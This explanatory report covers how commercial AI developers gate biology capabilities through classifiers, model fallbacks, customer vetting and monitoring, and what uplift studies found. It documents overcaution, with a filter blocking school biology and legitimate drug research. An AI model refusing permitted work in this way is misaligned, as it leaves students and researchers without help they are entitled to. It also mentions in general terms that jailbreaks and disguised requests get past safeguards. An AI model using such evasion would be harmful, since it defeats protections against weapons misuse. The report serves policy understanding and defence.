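# Access controls on the biology capabilities of commercial AI models, and their limits for biotech customers

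## What is being restricted, and how the restrictions began

Drug makers and research institutes use large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, to search the literature, analyse genetic data, design proteins and plan experiments. Part of this help would also serve someone who wanted to build a biological weapon. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, therefore withhold that part from the general public and release it to customers whose identity and purpose they have checked.

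The restrictions cover much of a biotech company's daily work. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic put on general sale in June 2026, passes requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model. Anthropic conceded in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". Customers without access to less restricted models miss a good deal. Anthropic had Claude Mythos 5.1, a later and less restricted model, design binders, which are proteins that attach to a chosen target in the body and often form the starting point of a medicine. Outside laboratories tested designs for 12 targets, and nearly half of the designs worked. A hit rate of 10 to 15% is typical, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*.

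### How a model reaches a customer

Most people use AI models through a chat website or app, either free or by subscription. Companies that want a model inside their own software use the API (application programming interface), which lets their programs send requests to the model and receive answers. The developer bills API use by the token, a fragment of text roughly as long as a short word. For Fable 5, Anthropic charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell Claude on their cloud platforms, where many companies already rent storage and computing power. Larger organisations often sign an enterprise agreement, a contract that covers many employees and has its own terms on security and data.

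These routes combine. Anthropic says that Benchling, which makes laboratory data software, uses Claude to help researchers structure their results. *Claude for life sciences* lists consultancies such as Deloitte and Accenture as Anthropic's partners. A scientist may therefore use the model without having a contract with its developer, which makes it harder to check who is asking.

However customers reach the model, they never hold a copy of it. Its weights, the very large set of numbers that makes up the model, stay in data centres run by the developer or its cloud partner. Every request and answer passes through these data centres, so the developer can screen the request before the model processes it, screen the answer before the customer sees it, send the request to a different model, keep a copy of the exchange, or close the account.

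Fable 5 offers examples of most of these. *Behold Mythos!* reported at the launch that customers can set the model either to refuse a flagged request or to hand it to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and that the user is notified when that happens. Anthropic also required all Fable 5 traffic, including traffic through resellers, to be stored for 30 days. After the launch, it suspended all access to the model and later restored it. Customers had no copy of their own to run during the suspension.

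Someone who stole a model's weights could run the model without any of these controls, so Anthropic paired its 2025 safeguards with more than 100 security measures. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes one that limits how fast data can leave the computers that store the weights. Because the files are so large, copying them would take a thief a long time, and the unusual traffic would give security staff a chance to notice. Access controls of this kind cannot be enforced on open-weight models, because their developers publish the files for anyone to download.

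### Dual use and uplift

Dual-use biology is biological work or knowledge that is useful in medicine and could also be used to make a weapon. For example, the maker of a live vaccine has to ask how to get a higher yield of virus from a cell culture, because production involves growing the pathogen that the vaccine protects against. An attacker might ask the same question, and the same answer would help both. Anthropic gives another example in captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists first isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

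Reading the question more closely does not help much in such cases, because the two askers differ in who they are and what they intend. Anthropic warns that capable attackers also know this and present dangerous tasks as ordinary research. A seller that has only the text can answer both people or neither, so it needs information from outside the conversation to treat them differently.

The harm an answer can do depends on uplift, which is how much further someone gets with the model than with the other resources available to them, such as textbooks and search engines. A fact that anyone can look up gives almost no uplift. Anthropic therefore aimed its 2025 safeguards at extended help that would give uplift through the whole course of a weapons project, not at single, commonly available facts such as the chemical formula of a well-known nerve agent.

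*Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (OpenAI, 2025) similarly describes training models to give the general public high-level explanations of dual-use subjects while leaving out step-by-step instructions and help with failing laboratory work. Experts can do much more with a high-level explanation than novices can. OpenAI's threshold for "High" biological capability reflects the same concern, referring to meaningful help for novices with basic relevant training. OpenAI acknowledged that an attacker would still need a laboratory and materials, but did not consider that barrier absolute. By June 2026 Anthropic was also worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with highly risky research, and withholding beginners' instructions does little to stop a group that already employs biologists.

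### The layers of control

A request for restricted help can run into five controls. The innermost is training, in which developers teach the model to refuse plainly harmful requests and to answer dual-use ones with caution. Anthropic's models had such training well before 2025. The known weakness of this training is the jailbreak, a wording or series of messages that gets the model to answer anyway.

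Classifiers are smaller automated systems that run alongside the model, read requests or answers, and flag those in a restricted subject. Anthropic writes rules that separate permitted from restricted content, produces training examples that match them, and trains the classifier on those examples. When the classifier flags a request, the service either blocks the answer or uses a fallback, a less capable model that answers instead. A harmless request that the classifier flags is a false positive. Loosening the filter reduces false positives but makes it likely to miss more dangerous requests.

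How much a customer loses from a fallback depends on the gap in capability between the two models, which can be small. In a 24-hour test of binder design, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports a score of 85.1% for the restricted model and 82.6% for Claude Opus 5.5, a model on general sale, tested with its safeguards off. A drug designer whose request goes to a model of that strength may lose little, provided that the weaker model's own safeguards allow the request. The fallback then also withholds less capability. However, binder design is a poor proxy for weapons work, and the gap may be wider on the tasks that worry Anthropic most.

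The next layer, after training and classifiers that work on text, is a check on the customer. In a know-your-customer (KYC) check, a practice taken from banking, the seller verifies who a customer is and what they want the service for. Customers who pass may enter a trusted access programme, which gives them a model with fewer biology restrictions. OpenAI's *Request access*, the application form for a life-science model called GPT-Rosalind, states that a member of the company's staff will review each submission. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* lists biosafety, security controls and intended use among the things the company considers.

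A contract then binds the customer to what it promised in its application. The contract can limit access to named staff and to the approved use declared in the application. It also sets what records the seller keeps. Many companies with trade secrets prefer zero data retention, which means the seller does not keep their requests and answers. That preference conflicts with monitoring, the last layer of control.

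Companies monitor a customer's traffic both during use and afterwards. The later check, called offline monitoring, looks for patterns that single requests do not show, such as a weapons project broken into innocent-looking pieces. OpenAI combines automated systems with human reviewers, and it may suspend an account, investigate the user further and, in the worst cases, notify the police. An OpenAI executive told Axios that the company needed "near perfection" and that people had to catch quickly whatever the automated detection missed (*OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent*, 2025). That standard is very high, given that the companies themselves say the earlier layers make mistakes.

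Ordinary customers mostly encounter the model's refusals, the classifiers and the monitoring. Identity checks and special contract terms matter mainly to customers who want the biology restrictions loosened, and those customers still face limits. OpenAI's special access programme, for example, blocks content associated with weaponisation, and the company still monitors for abuse.

Anthropic and OpenAI loosen their restrictions in different ways. Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names, Fable for the general public and Mythos for vetted customers, with different safeguards on each. Because only the filter differs between the two products, an error in it can expose the model's full capability to an unvetted user. OpenAI offers selected institutions a less restricted version of its ordinary services, and has also built a specialised model, GPT-Rosalind, for qualified organisations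 only.

### From the first safeguards to the verification programmes

The main steps came within about sixteen months.

- May 2025: Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with real-time classifiers against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the first release under the stricter standard that it described in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).
- 2025: OpenAI announced in June that it was preparing fuller access for vetted institutions, and then set up its special access programme for selected life-science customers with service agreements.
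- April 2026: OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind for qualified customers, with Amgen and Moderna among the first, as Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* reported.
- June 2026: Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale with almost all biology blocked, and Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) described how the system would reroute higher-risk requests to Opus 4.8.
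- September 2026: Anthropic introduced the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives vetted professionals access to Claude models with safeguards better suited to biological research.

In May 2025 Anthropic blocked a narrow class of weapons-related content as a precaution, before it had determined whether Opus 4 needed the protection. A year later it blocked nearly all biology content. Anthropic explained that it was no longer certain a narrow block would suffice, and that it had prioritized a quick release over a precise filter. It later estimated that a better filter would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months. Programmers and analysts got the model sooner as a result, but the broad block mostly hampered biologists.

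On August 7, 2026, Anthropic replaced the biology classifier with a narrower one, which cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. The change mainly helped students, clinicians and people with everyday health questions. Professional research was still restricted, so drug developers needed the exemption more than they needed a better classifier.

Anthropic introduced its exemption in stages. At the June launch it promised that some biomedical researchers and companies could join a trusted access programme "in the coming weeks". In August it still described professional access as a gap that it was committed to closing. By the time it released Fable 5.1, it had enrolled its first participants in partnership with the US government, but it initially limited Mythos 5.1 to a set of US organisations. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) likewise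 offered the model to qualified enterprise customers in the United States, and OpenAI did not open the programme to eligible organisations worldwide until September 11, 2026. A European biotech company could therefore face the new filter on the day Fable 5 went on sale and wait three months before it could apply for GPT-Rosalind.

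## Deciding which biological help is dangerous enough to restrict

Before a developer can filter requests or vet customers, it has to decide how much biological help is too much, and for whom. The same answer might save a virology professor an afternoon and be useless to a student, or the reverse. AI companies define these limits in their safety policies as capability thresholds. Each threshold describes what a model would enable a certain kind of person to do. If a company thinks a model may have reached a threshold, it adds safeguards before selling the model.

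### The thresholds and the attackers behind them

Anthropic and OpenAI both use a lower threshold for known weapons and a higher one for new weapons. The table compares the definitions in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect in July, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the help makes possible | Planned response |
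|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree | Making or obtaining a chemical or biological weapon that could do catastrophic damage, and using it | Classifiers, exemptions for trusted users, security for the weights |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-funded team that lacks a world-leading specialist | Designing and using a new weapon with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19 | Protections at least as strong, over a wider range of uses |
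| OpenAI, "High" | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Creating a known biological or chemical threat | Safeguards against misuse before release |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | An expert, or nobody at all if the model can run the whole process through laboratory equipment | Developing a highly dangerous new threat, or producing a regulated or new one without human involvement | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |

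Anthropic (2026) reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own first policy, which dates from September 2023.

Neither company's lower threshold concerns a complete beginner, although OpenAI uses the word "novice". Both definitions leave open how many such people a model would have to help. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* complained that OpenAI's High level could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. This matters for testing because a model that enabled one novice in ten thousand would look harmless in any trial of a realistic size.

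Anthropic defines its higher threshold around a team of attackers with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. The team lacks only one of the world's few hundred top experts, and a model crosses the threshold if it can replace that expert from designing the weapon through using it. Anthropic would respond by extending its existing protections to more topics, while OpenAI has committed to stop development at its Critical level, so OpenAI has more to lose from such a finding. In cybersecurity, OpenAI has already announced that it could not rule out Critical capabilities. In biology it has stayed one level lower, and OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) rates the June version of its life-science model High.

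Both companies measure how much a model helps by comparing it with weaker AI. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline. For its novel-weapons threshold, Anthropic uses an attacker with nothing better than, for example, the best AI models of 2023. If each model were instead compared with its predecessor, every release could seem to add only a little help, even if the total increase were large.

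OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet Californian and European law, sorts models into three tiers. The upper two repeat the High and Critical definitions. The lowest is for models that give experts only minor help, such as finding literature, troubleshooting common failures and giving step-by-step procedures with specific parameters. Biotech customers routinely ask for such help. But the tiers rate whole models rather than single requests, so once a model reaches the second tier, its safeguards may also catch questions that a weaker model would have answered freely.

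OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. Anthropic did the same with Claude Opus 4 in 2025. This reduces the chance of releasing something dangerous by mistake, but legitimate users face restrictions that may prove unnecessary and can last for as long as the evidence stays unclear.

This scheme is poorly suited to states with their own weapons programmes. OpenAI's High level is about terrorism by non-state groups. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, the technical report released with the model, Anthropic conceded that a determined state could have a significant chance of gaining access to the model's biology capabilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights.

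### Why virology gets special treatment

A virus can spread far beyond the people an attacker first infects, while most other weapons do their damage locally. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gives this as one of two main reasons for concentrating on biology. OpenAI also builds safeguards against chemical weapons, but it prioritizes biology tests and uses their results to rate both fields because it considers biological threats potentially more severe. It gives nuclear weapons less attention because the necessary information is classified and fissile material is hard to get. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes an Institute for Security and Technology survey of over 100 national security specialists. The specialists were also more worried about pandemic agents than chemical attacks, and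 70% thought that AI already made the development of a bioweapon meaningfully more likely, or would within two to three years.

Anthropic's other reason is that the materials have become easier to get. DNA synthesis costs less than it used to, suppliers sell standardised reagent kits, and basic molecular biology equipment is widely available. If materials are less of an obstacle, an attacker's success depends more on know-how, which a language model supplies.

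Much of that know-how is tacit knowledge, which people find hard to put into words or never write down. An experienced virologist can tell from small visual cues when a reaction is ready, and knows which steps a published protocol leaves out. A beginner normally learns this from a colleague. The internet is a poor substitute, partly because it is full of contradictory advice and partly because a web page cannot suggest what went wrong in a particular experiment. A capable model might, which is why developers pay so much attention to troubleshooting.

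Legitimate companies need the same troubleshooting. Gene therapy developers often use harmless viruses to carry DNA into a patient's cells, so they routinely grow, modify and purify viruses. A restriction on practical virology help covers the core of their business.

### What the virology scores can and cannot show

The best-known measure of this skill is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, developed with the Center for AI Safety. Its multiple-choice questions, some with images, cover practical problems in virology experiments. Human experts averaged 22% on questions within their own specialities. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of these experts, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models. That result did much to shift concern about virology from future models to current ones.

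Scores have since risen so far that the expert baseline no longer separates leading models. Mythos 5 scored 56%, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, gives the newer model 58%. Anthropic had meanwhile updated the software that runs the test. Claude Opus 5 beat Mythos 5 by three points under the old version but trailed it by four under the new one, so differences of a few points between current models mean very little.

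OpenAI uses a separate set of unpublished SecureBio questions. Its life-science model, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, scored 51.2% on them, slightly below the 53.7% of GPT-5.5, the general model OpenAI built it from. OpenAI had not trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 specifically on virology. A model built for biologists can therefore be slightly weaker than a general model in virology, the subject that worries developers most.

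To test something closer to tacit knowledge, OpenAI asked scientists with PhDs to write down 52 procedures they had used themselves, and to alter any that came from publications. The scientists wrote three questions about each procedure, describing a realistic mistake and the failed result. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 answered 53% correctly and GPT-5.5 answered 44%. Because the material was never online, the models could not have memorised it. But experts wrote the questions, and they knew which details to mention. Someone new to the laboratory may miss the important detail or describe it wrongly.

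Anthropic's models pass most of the tests that it can run quickly, so it can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low. Passing them is not strong evidence that the risk is high either, and Anthropic calls the result a "zone of ambiguity".

### What happened when novices went into the laboratory

Researchers can measure uplift more directly by comparing what people achieve with a model to what others achieve with only the internet. In 2024 Anthropic tried this with eight people and some basic laboratory protocols, and saw no benefit from the model. Both groups did surprisingly well, which Anthropic took as a hint that tacit knowledge might be less of a barrier than many had suggested. The pilot was too small and its tasks too easy to support firm conclusions.

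Results differed on written tasks. In trials Anthropic described in 2025, participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon, and biodefence experts graded the plans. People using Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored much higher than people with only the internet and made far fewer critical mistakes. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that novices with language models outperformed novices with only the internet on a range of computer-based biology tasks, and in some cases outperformed experts.

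The largest hands-on laboratory test had a much less dramatic result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial, run by the research organisation Active Site, of 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They attended 39 four-hour sessions at a laboratory in Massachusetts over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Of these participants, 77 were assigned to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers off. The other 76 had only the internet.

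The participants worked on five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the product. They had goals but no protocols, and had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They received only safety training and, before being assigned to groups, four hours of training on how to use language models. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

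Only four of the 77 participants with models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who had the internet but no models (6.6%), a difference well within the range of chance. The models seemed to help most with cell culture, the work of keeping cells alive and growing. The model group succeeded at this task 68.8% of the time and the internet group 55.3%, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The gap was wider, and statistically significant, among participants who attended nearly all the sessions.

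Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that access to language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range ran from 0.74, which would mean that access made success less likely, to 2.62. Participants with language models also got further through the procedures, with higher completion at 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

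Usage records help explain the modest effect. The models gave usable instructions for cell culture, but for the cloning task, which involves assembling pieces of DNA, they often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants who used the models more did no better in cell culture, and 40% of the model group never uploaded an image. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, which makes sense if the hard part is seeing how to carry out the steps carefully by hand.

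The trial was too small for its actual success rates. Its designers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to finish the core tasks. Hong and colleagues calculated that, at the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The main result therefore cannot rule out a benefit that a biosecurity official would care about. But the trial also simplified some tasks and left out some obstacles that a real attacker would face, such as acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, so success would not have shown that a novice could carry out a whole project alone.

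### What the tests with experts found

Anthropic's higher threshold concerns trained people, and the company relies on its own exercises to assess it. In the exercise that worried Anthropic most, six biologists with PhDs had 16 hours to plan how to protect rice from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Each was paired with a language model expert and had Mythos 5. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease and three were generalists. Two of the three generalist teams beat every specialist team on scientific quality and feasibility, and the graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

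Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. But with three teams on each side, the order could easily have been due to chance. When the company repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1, using two specialist and three generalist teams, the specialists came out slightly ahead. The graders still could not reliably tell the two kinds of plan apart, and seven of nine participants thought they could not have finished the task without the model. The two rounds together suggest that a good generalist with a model can write a plan nearly as good as a specialist's. But no team in either round worked without the model, and nobody tested the plans in a greenhouse, so there is little evidence beyond the graders' opinion for either the time saved or the quality of the plans.

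Exercises closer to weapons work gave mixed results too. Five teams of three, each with a biologist, an operational expert and an experienced user of language models, worked on catastrophic scenarios with Mythos 5. They reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but close examination found critical gaps in all of their plans. In a chemical exercise, seven chemists with the model did significantly better than three with only the internet, although Anthropic judged that the planned attacks still faced physical and scaling problems that the model could not solve.

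Anthropic asked outside experts to rate Mythos 5.1's help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (insights that few people in the world could provide). The biologists' median rating was 2, which means the help saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Two chemists compared the model to a knowledgeable colleague, and a third chemist gave it a 0. No expert has yet given any of Anthropic's models a 4.

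The experts also reported that Mythos 5.1 gave optimistic plans, backed down when challenged, made order-of-magnitude errors and presented guesses as figures. Users who knew how to question it tended to catch these errors, while others carried them into their plans. Hong and colleagues similarly suggested, as one possible explanation for their own result, that novices may not know enough to recognise a wrong answer. If so, a model of this kind is more useful to people who already know some biology.

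Anthropic concluded that neither Mythos 5 nor Mythos 5.1 crossed its novel-weapons threshold, mainly because both were weak at original ideas and strategic judgement. It called the decision on Mythos 5 much less clear than earlier ones, and thought the model could probably speed up a well-resourced expert team and materially improve its chances of success. The evidence for such decisions comes largely from the company selling the model. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, notes that the conclusion depends heavily on exercises with people. These exercises are slow to run and hard for anyone else to repeat.

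OpenAI's automated design tests gave clearer results, at least for GPT-Rosalind-5.5. In one, the model had to pick the single working protein from five similar candidates. It succeeded about 3% of the time, while OpenAI's threshold for concern was 50%. In another, the model's DNA designs beat those of a freely available program about 14% of the time, against a threshold of 80%. Anthropic's models did far better on a different design task, in which they had to predict how RNA sequences would perform and propose better ones. On the prediction part, Mythos 5 scored above the 90th percentile of 57 skilled people. The tasks differ too much to compare the companies, but they show that "good at biological design" can mean very different things.

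### The argument over what to restrict

The trial at Active Site gives people who think the restrictions go too far a good case. The models had no classifiers and the participants had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, yet the group with AI did no better at the main task than the group without it. High scores on written tests had led experts and practised forecasters to expect much more. In a companion survey, they predicted that 27% of the AI group would finish, about five times the share that did. If the danger is that AI will turn beginners into virologists, a sceptic could reasonably ask why vaccine researchers should lose access to a useful tool because of an effect that a careful trial could not find.

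Developers can answer that the trial tested old models. It ended in August 2025, and participants got access to GPT-5 only in the last weeks. Anthropic has complained that such studies take so long that stronger models are on sale before the results arrive. A company that waited for proof would therefore always make its decision after releasing the product. And because the harm at issue is a pandemic, even a small increase in the number of people able to start one could outweigh considerable inconvenience to researchers. This argument is strongest for a narrow block on the most dangerous help, and weaker for blocking most of a science, because each topic a developer adds further hinders medicine.

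Some of the disagreement is about how much uplift would matter. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that if a future repeat of the 2025 trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. The 2025 trial itself probably rules out an effect that large for the models it tested. The forecasters' risk estimates also moved closer together after they saw the results and each other's answers, so further trials might narrow the dispute even if each one is out of date when it appears.

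*LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that AI help for experts matters more than help for novices and will come first, and that researchers should test realistic attackers in realistic scenarios. The results so far give this some support, because the models' errors are less of a hindrance to users who can recognise them. The people who could misuse a model most effectively have much the same training as the customers an access programme is meant to serve, so a biology degree alone is not a reason to trust someone.

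Restrictions also depend less on the formal thresholds than they appear to. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 fell short of the novel-weapons threshold but still put the new biology block on Fable 5, the public version of the same model, because it thought the model might already replace world-class experts in a few areas. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes keeping the existing thresholds as red lines and adding warning levels between them, based on which obstacles to weapons development a model has started to remove. Biotech customers could then learn earlier, and more precisely, which kinds of work a new model is likely to refuse, though the warning levels would still depend on the same imperfect tests.

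## Filtering biology requests from unverified customers

Most people who ask a commercial model about biology have not verified their identity with the developer. The developer has to judge from the text alone, almost instantly and for every message, whether an answer is too dangerous to give. Anthropic has explained in some detail how its filters work, and its experience with Claude Fable 5 in the summer of 2026 showed how a very cautious filter affects ordinary users.

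### How Anthropic builds a classifier

Building a filter starts with a set of written rules, which Anthropic calls a constitution. For the filter on Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, Anthropic sorted possible uses into three groups: prohibited uses, clearly permissible uses, and uses that could be permissible but might also help someone build a weapon. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which introduced the method, gives a simple example of rules that allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

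Anthropic then has Claude use the rules to write many example requests and answers for each group. Anthropic has these translated into other languages and rewritten in different styles so that the classifier does not depend on particular wording. The classifier is a language model trained on these examples to flag the restricted ones and let the rest through. Anthropic also adds harmless questions from a contractor to the training data to make false positives less likely.

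The first version used one classifier for requests and another for answers. This was a weakness because an answer can look harmless when read without the question. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a two-stage system. The first stage screens all traffic with a check that takes very little compute, because it uses numbers the model already computes while processing the text. If an exchange looks suspicious, a stronger classifier examines the question and answer together. The first stage can wrongly flag many exchanges, since a flag only sends the exchange to the stronger classifier. The whole system added about 1% to the compute required, compared with 23.7% for the earlier version.

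Neither version affected the average user much. With the first, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 conversations, a change that was not statistically significant. The newer system refused 0.05% of harmless requests during a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. But these averages include everyone who uses Claude for programming or writing emails, and biologists can be refused much more often.

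Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes an experiment in which retraining a classifier on newly discovered attacks cut the success rate of similar attacks from 11% to 0.53%. The classifier was already wrongly flagging 17.9% of a set of graduate-level biology questions, and the retraining raised this to 21.5%. Anthropic thought it could probably fix the increase by adding more examples of advanced but harmless biology.

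Anthropic also ran its filter for Opus 4 on the practical laboratory questions of the Virology Capabilities Test. For 72.3% of the questions, the filter blocked either the question or the model's answer. Anthropic presented this as evidence that the filter's coverage was broad enough. But the test omits some clearly hazardous material, so many of the blocked questions were probably ones a working virologist might ask.

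### What happens to a flagged request

For Fable 5, Anthropic kept its earlier models' weapons classifiers, which block requests outright, and added a much broader filter for biology and chemistry.

When the broader filter flags a request in one of Anthropic's own apps, the service automatically reruns it on an Opus model, shows a notice and labels the answer with that model's name. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the rest of the conversation then stays on Opus unless the user switches back. Switching back may not help, because the flagged request remains in the conversation and can trigger the filter again. Users who don't want an answer from the weaker model can turn the fallback off, and a flagged request will then pause the conversation.

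The API has no fallback by default, so a flagged request fails and the customer's program receives a code giving the reason. Engineers must either program a response to the failure or opt in to a fallback on Anthropic's side. Otherwise, a program that analyses laboratory data overnight could stop at the first flagged request.

Even when the fallback works, it can leave users unsure which model answered. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes how this affected independent testers of Fable 5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The tool recorded the change of model in a separate log entry, not in the text of the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model they had tested. A drug company that compares several models on its own research questions could easily attribute an answer from Opus to Fable 5.

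Anthropic applies the filter to everything the model reads, including uploaded files, web search results and notes saved from earlier conversations. A virology manuscript could therefore trigger it even if a scientist only asks for help with its formatting.

### The launch of Fable 5

When Fable 5 went on sale on June 9, 2026, Anthropic said it had made the filter broad both because it worried about well-resourced attackers and because its models had become better at real scientific tasks. In its example, the models had to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the outer shell of an adeno-associated virus, a type of virus used to carry gene therapies into cells. Dyno Therapeutics, which works on these viruses, supplied unpublished variants for the test. Anthropic had not trained its models for this task, but the strongest of them outperformed specialised protein models.

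Anthropic warned that the same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus. It also acknowledged that shell assembly is the simplest trait to predict in this setting, so predicting it is still a long way from designing any working virus. The result is better evidence that the model would be useful to a gene therapy company.

At launch, Fable 5's safeguards for biology, cybersecurity and the other restricted subjects together affected fewer than 5% of sessions. People who asked about biology often triggered the filter, including with questions about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reported that some users' sessions stopped in the middle of a task, and that the blocking had become a running joke.

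A small test by an outside user put numbers on the problem. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* used 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard collection of exam questions, with 15 from each of eight subjects. The filter blocked 43 of them:

| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
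| Computer security | 0 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 in each |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. Claude Opus 4.8, the fallback model at the time, answered all 120 questions when the tester sent them to it directly, so an older model with a narrower filter would have served a biology student better. The results show that the filter was reacting to biology as a subject and made little distinction between classroom and laboratory questions, though fifteen questions per subject are too few to show that it was generally stricter with school biology than with virology.

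### The safety margin and the August rewrite

Anthropic explained the problem in August 2026 with a diagram that arranges biology requests from harmful to benign. Clearly harmful requests are at one end, followed by dual-use requests, and both are meant to trigger the filter. The next group, which Anthropic calls a safety margin, contains requests that are very likely benign but that it blocks out of caution. Clearly benign requests are at the other end.

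Classifiers make most of their mistakes on borderline cases, so if Anthropic drew the line exactly where dual-use work begins, some dangerous requests would be allowed. Some safety margin is therefore hard to avoid. At the launch of Fable 5, however, the margin was so wide that it included school biology.

Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules to narrow what it flags, with advice from experts inside and outside the company. The new rules describe permitted uses in much more detail. Anthropic then used them to produce new training data and retrained the classifier, which cut biology-related fallbacks by 85%. Some of the requests that now get through could be ones the classifier should have flagged. Anthropic checked for this and reported that the new classifier would "generally" still flag harmful and dual-use research, so it may miss some.

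Anthropic introduced the new filter in its own apps and API first, with the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft to follow. Fable 5.1, released in September, kept the biology safeguards of Fable 5.

The rewrite did not change how most professional work is handled. Anthropic's current guidance, which also covers Fable 5.1 and 5.2, lists drug design alongside virology, toxicology and molecular design, and says that a large fraction of dual-use requests may fall back to another model. It does not recommend any of the three models for professional biology research or drug development. Flagged biology requests now go to Opus 5, not to the newer Opus 5.5. Opus 5 has its own safeguards, which can reject a scientist's request again after the first filter has rejected it.

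Anthropic and its customers may also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Anthropic defines a false positive as a flag on content that its rules do not cover, and its rules cover dual-use biology. So when a vaccine developer asks about growing a virus and the filter sends the question to Opus 5, that is not a false positive by Anthropic's definition, even if the developer is harmless.

Anthropic charges for requests that the biology filter stops before the model has produced any output, partly to make it expensive for attackers to probe the filter. It does not charge for cybersecurity requests stopped at the same point. Anthropic explains that the biology filter is among those with the lowest false positive rates, though it may still flag a virologist's legitimate questions every day.

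### Why most flags are false alarms

Dangerous requests are presumably very rare, which limits what any filter can achieve. Suppose, for illustration, that a model receives 10 million requests a month, 10 of them from people trying to build a weapon, and that a classifier catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Each month it would flag about 100,000 harmless requests along with about 10 malicious ones.

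On average, the classifier will then catch 9.9 malicious requests and flag about 100,000 harmless ones. Only about one in 10,000 flagged requests is malicious, even though the classifier is right 99% of the time. The table shows how these numbers change as the false positive rate falls and everything else stays the same.

| False positive rate | Harmless requests flagged | Malicious requests flagged | Share of flags that are real |
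|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.15% (an 85% cut) | 15,000 | 10 | 1 in 1,500 |
| 0.05% (the rate measured on Sonnet 4.5) | 5,000 | 10 | 1 in 500 |
| 0.0001% | 10 | 10 | 1 in 2 |

In this example, an improvement as large as the one Anthropic made in August would spare 85,000 people an unnecessary fallback each month, but would still leave 15,000 false flags alongside 10 correct ones. For half of the flags to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only one in every million harmless requests.

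Nobody knows the true number of malicious requests, but the conclusion does not depend much on it. With 1,000 a month instead of 10, about 99% of the flags would still be false at the 1% rate.

Human reviewers could check the flagged requests, which is more practical when the false positive rate is lower. At five minutes per request, 100,000 flags would need about 50 full-time reviewers, and 15,000 would need about eight. Reviewers would easily recognise the question about giraffes, but they would have much more trouble with a competent question about purifying a virus, because they would be reading the same text as the classifier.

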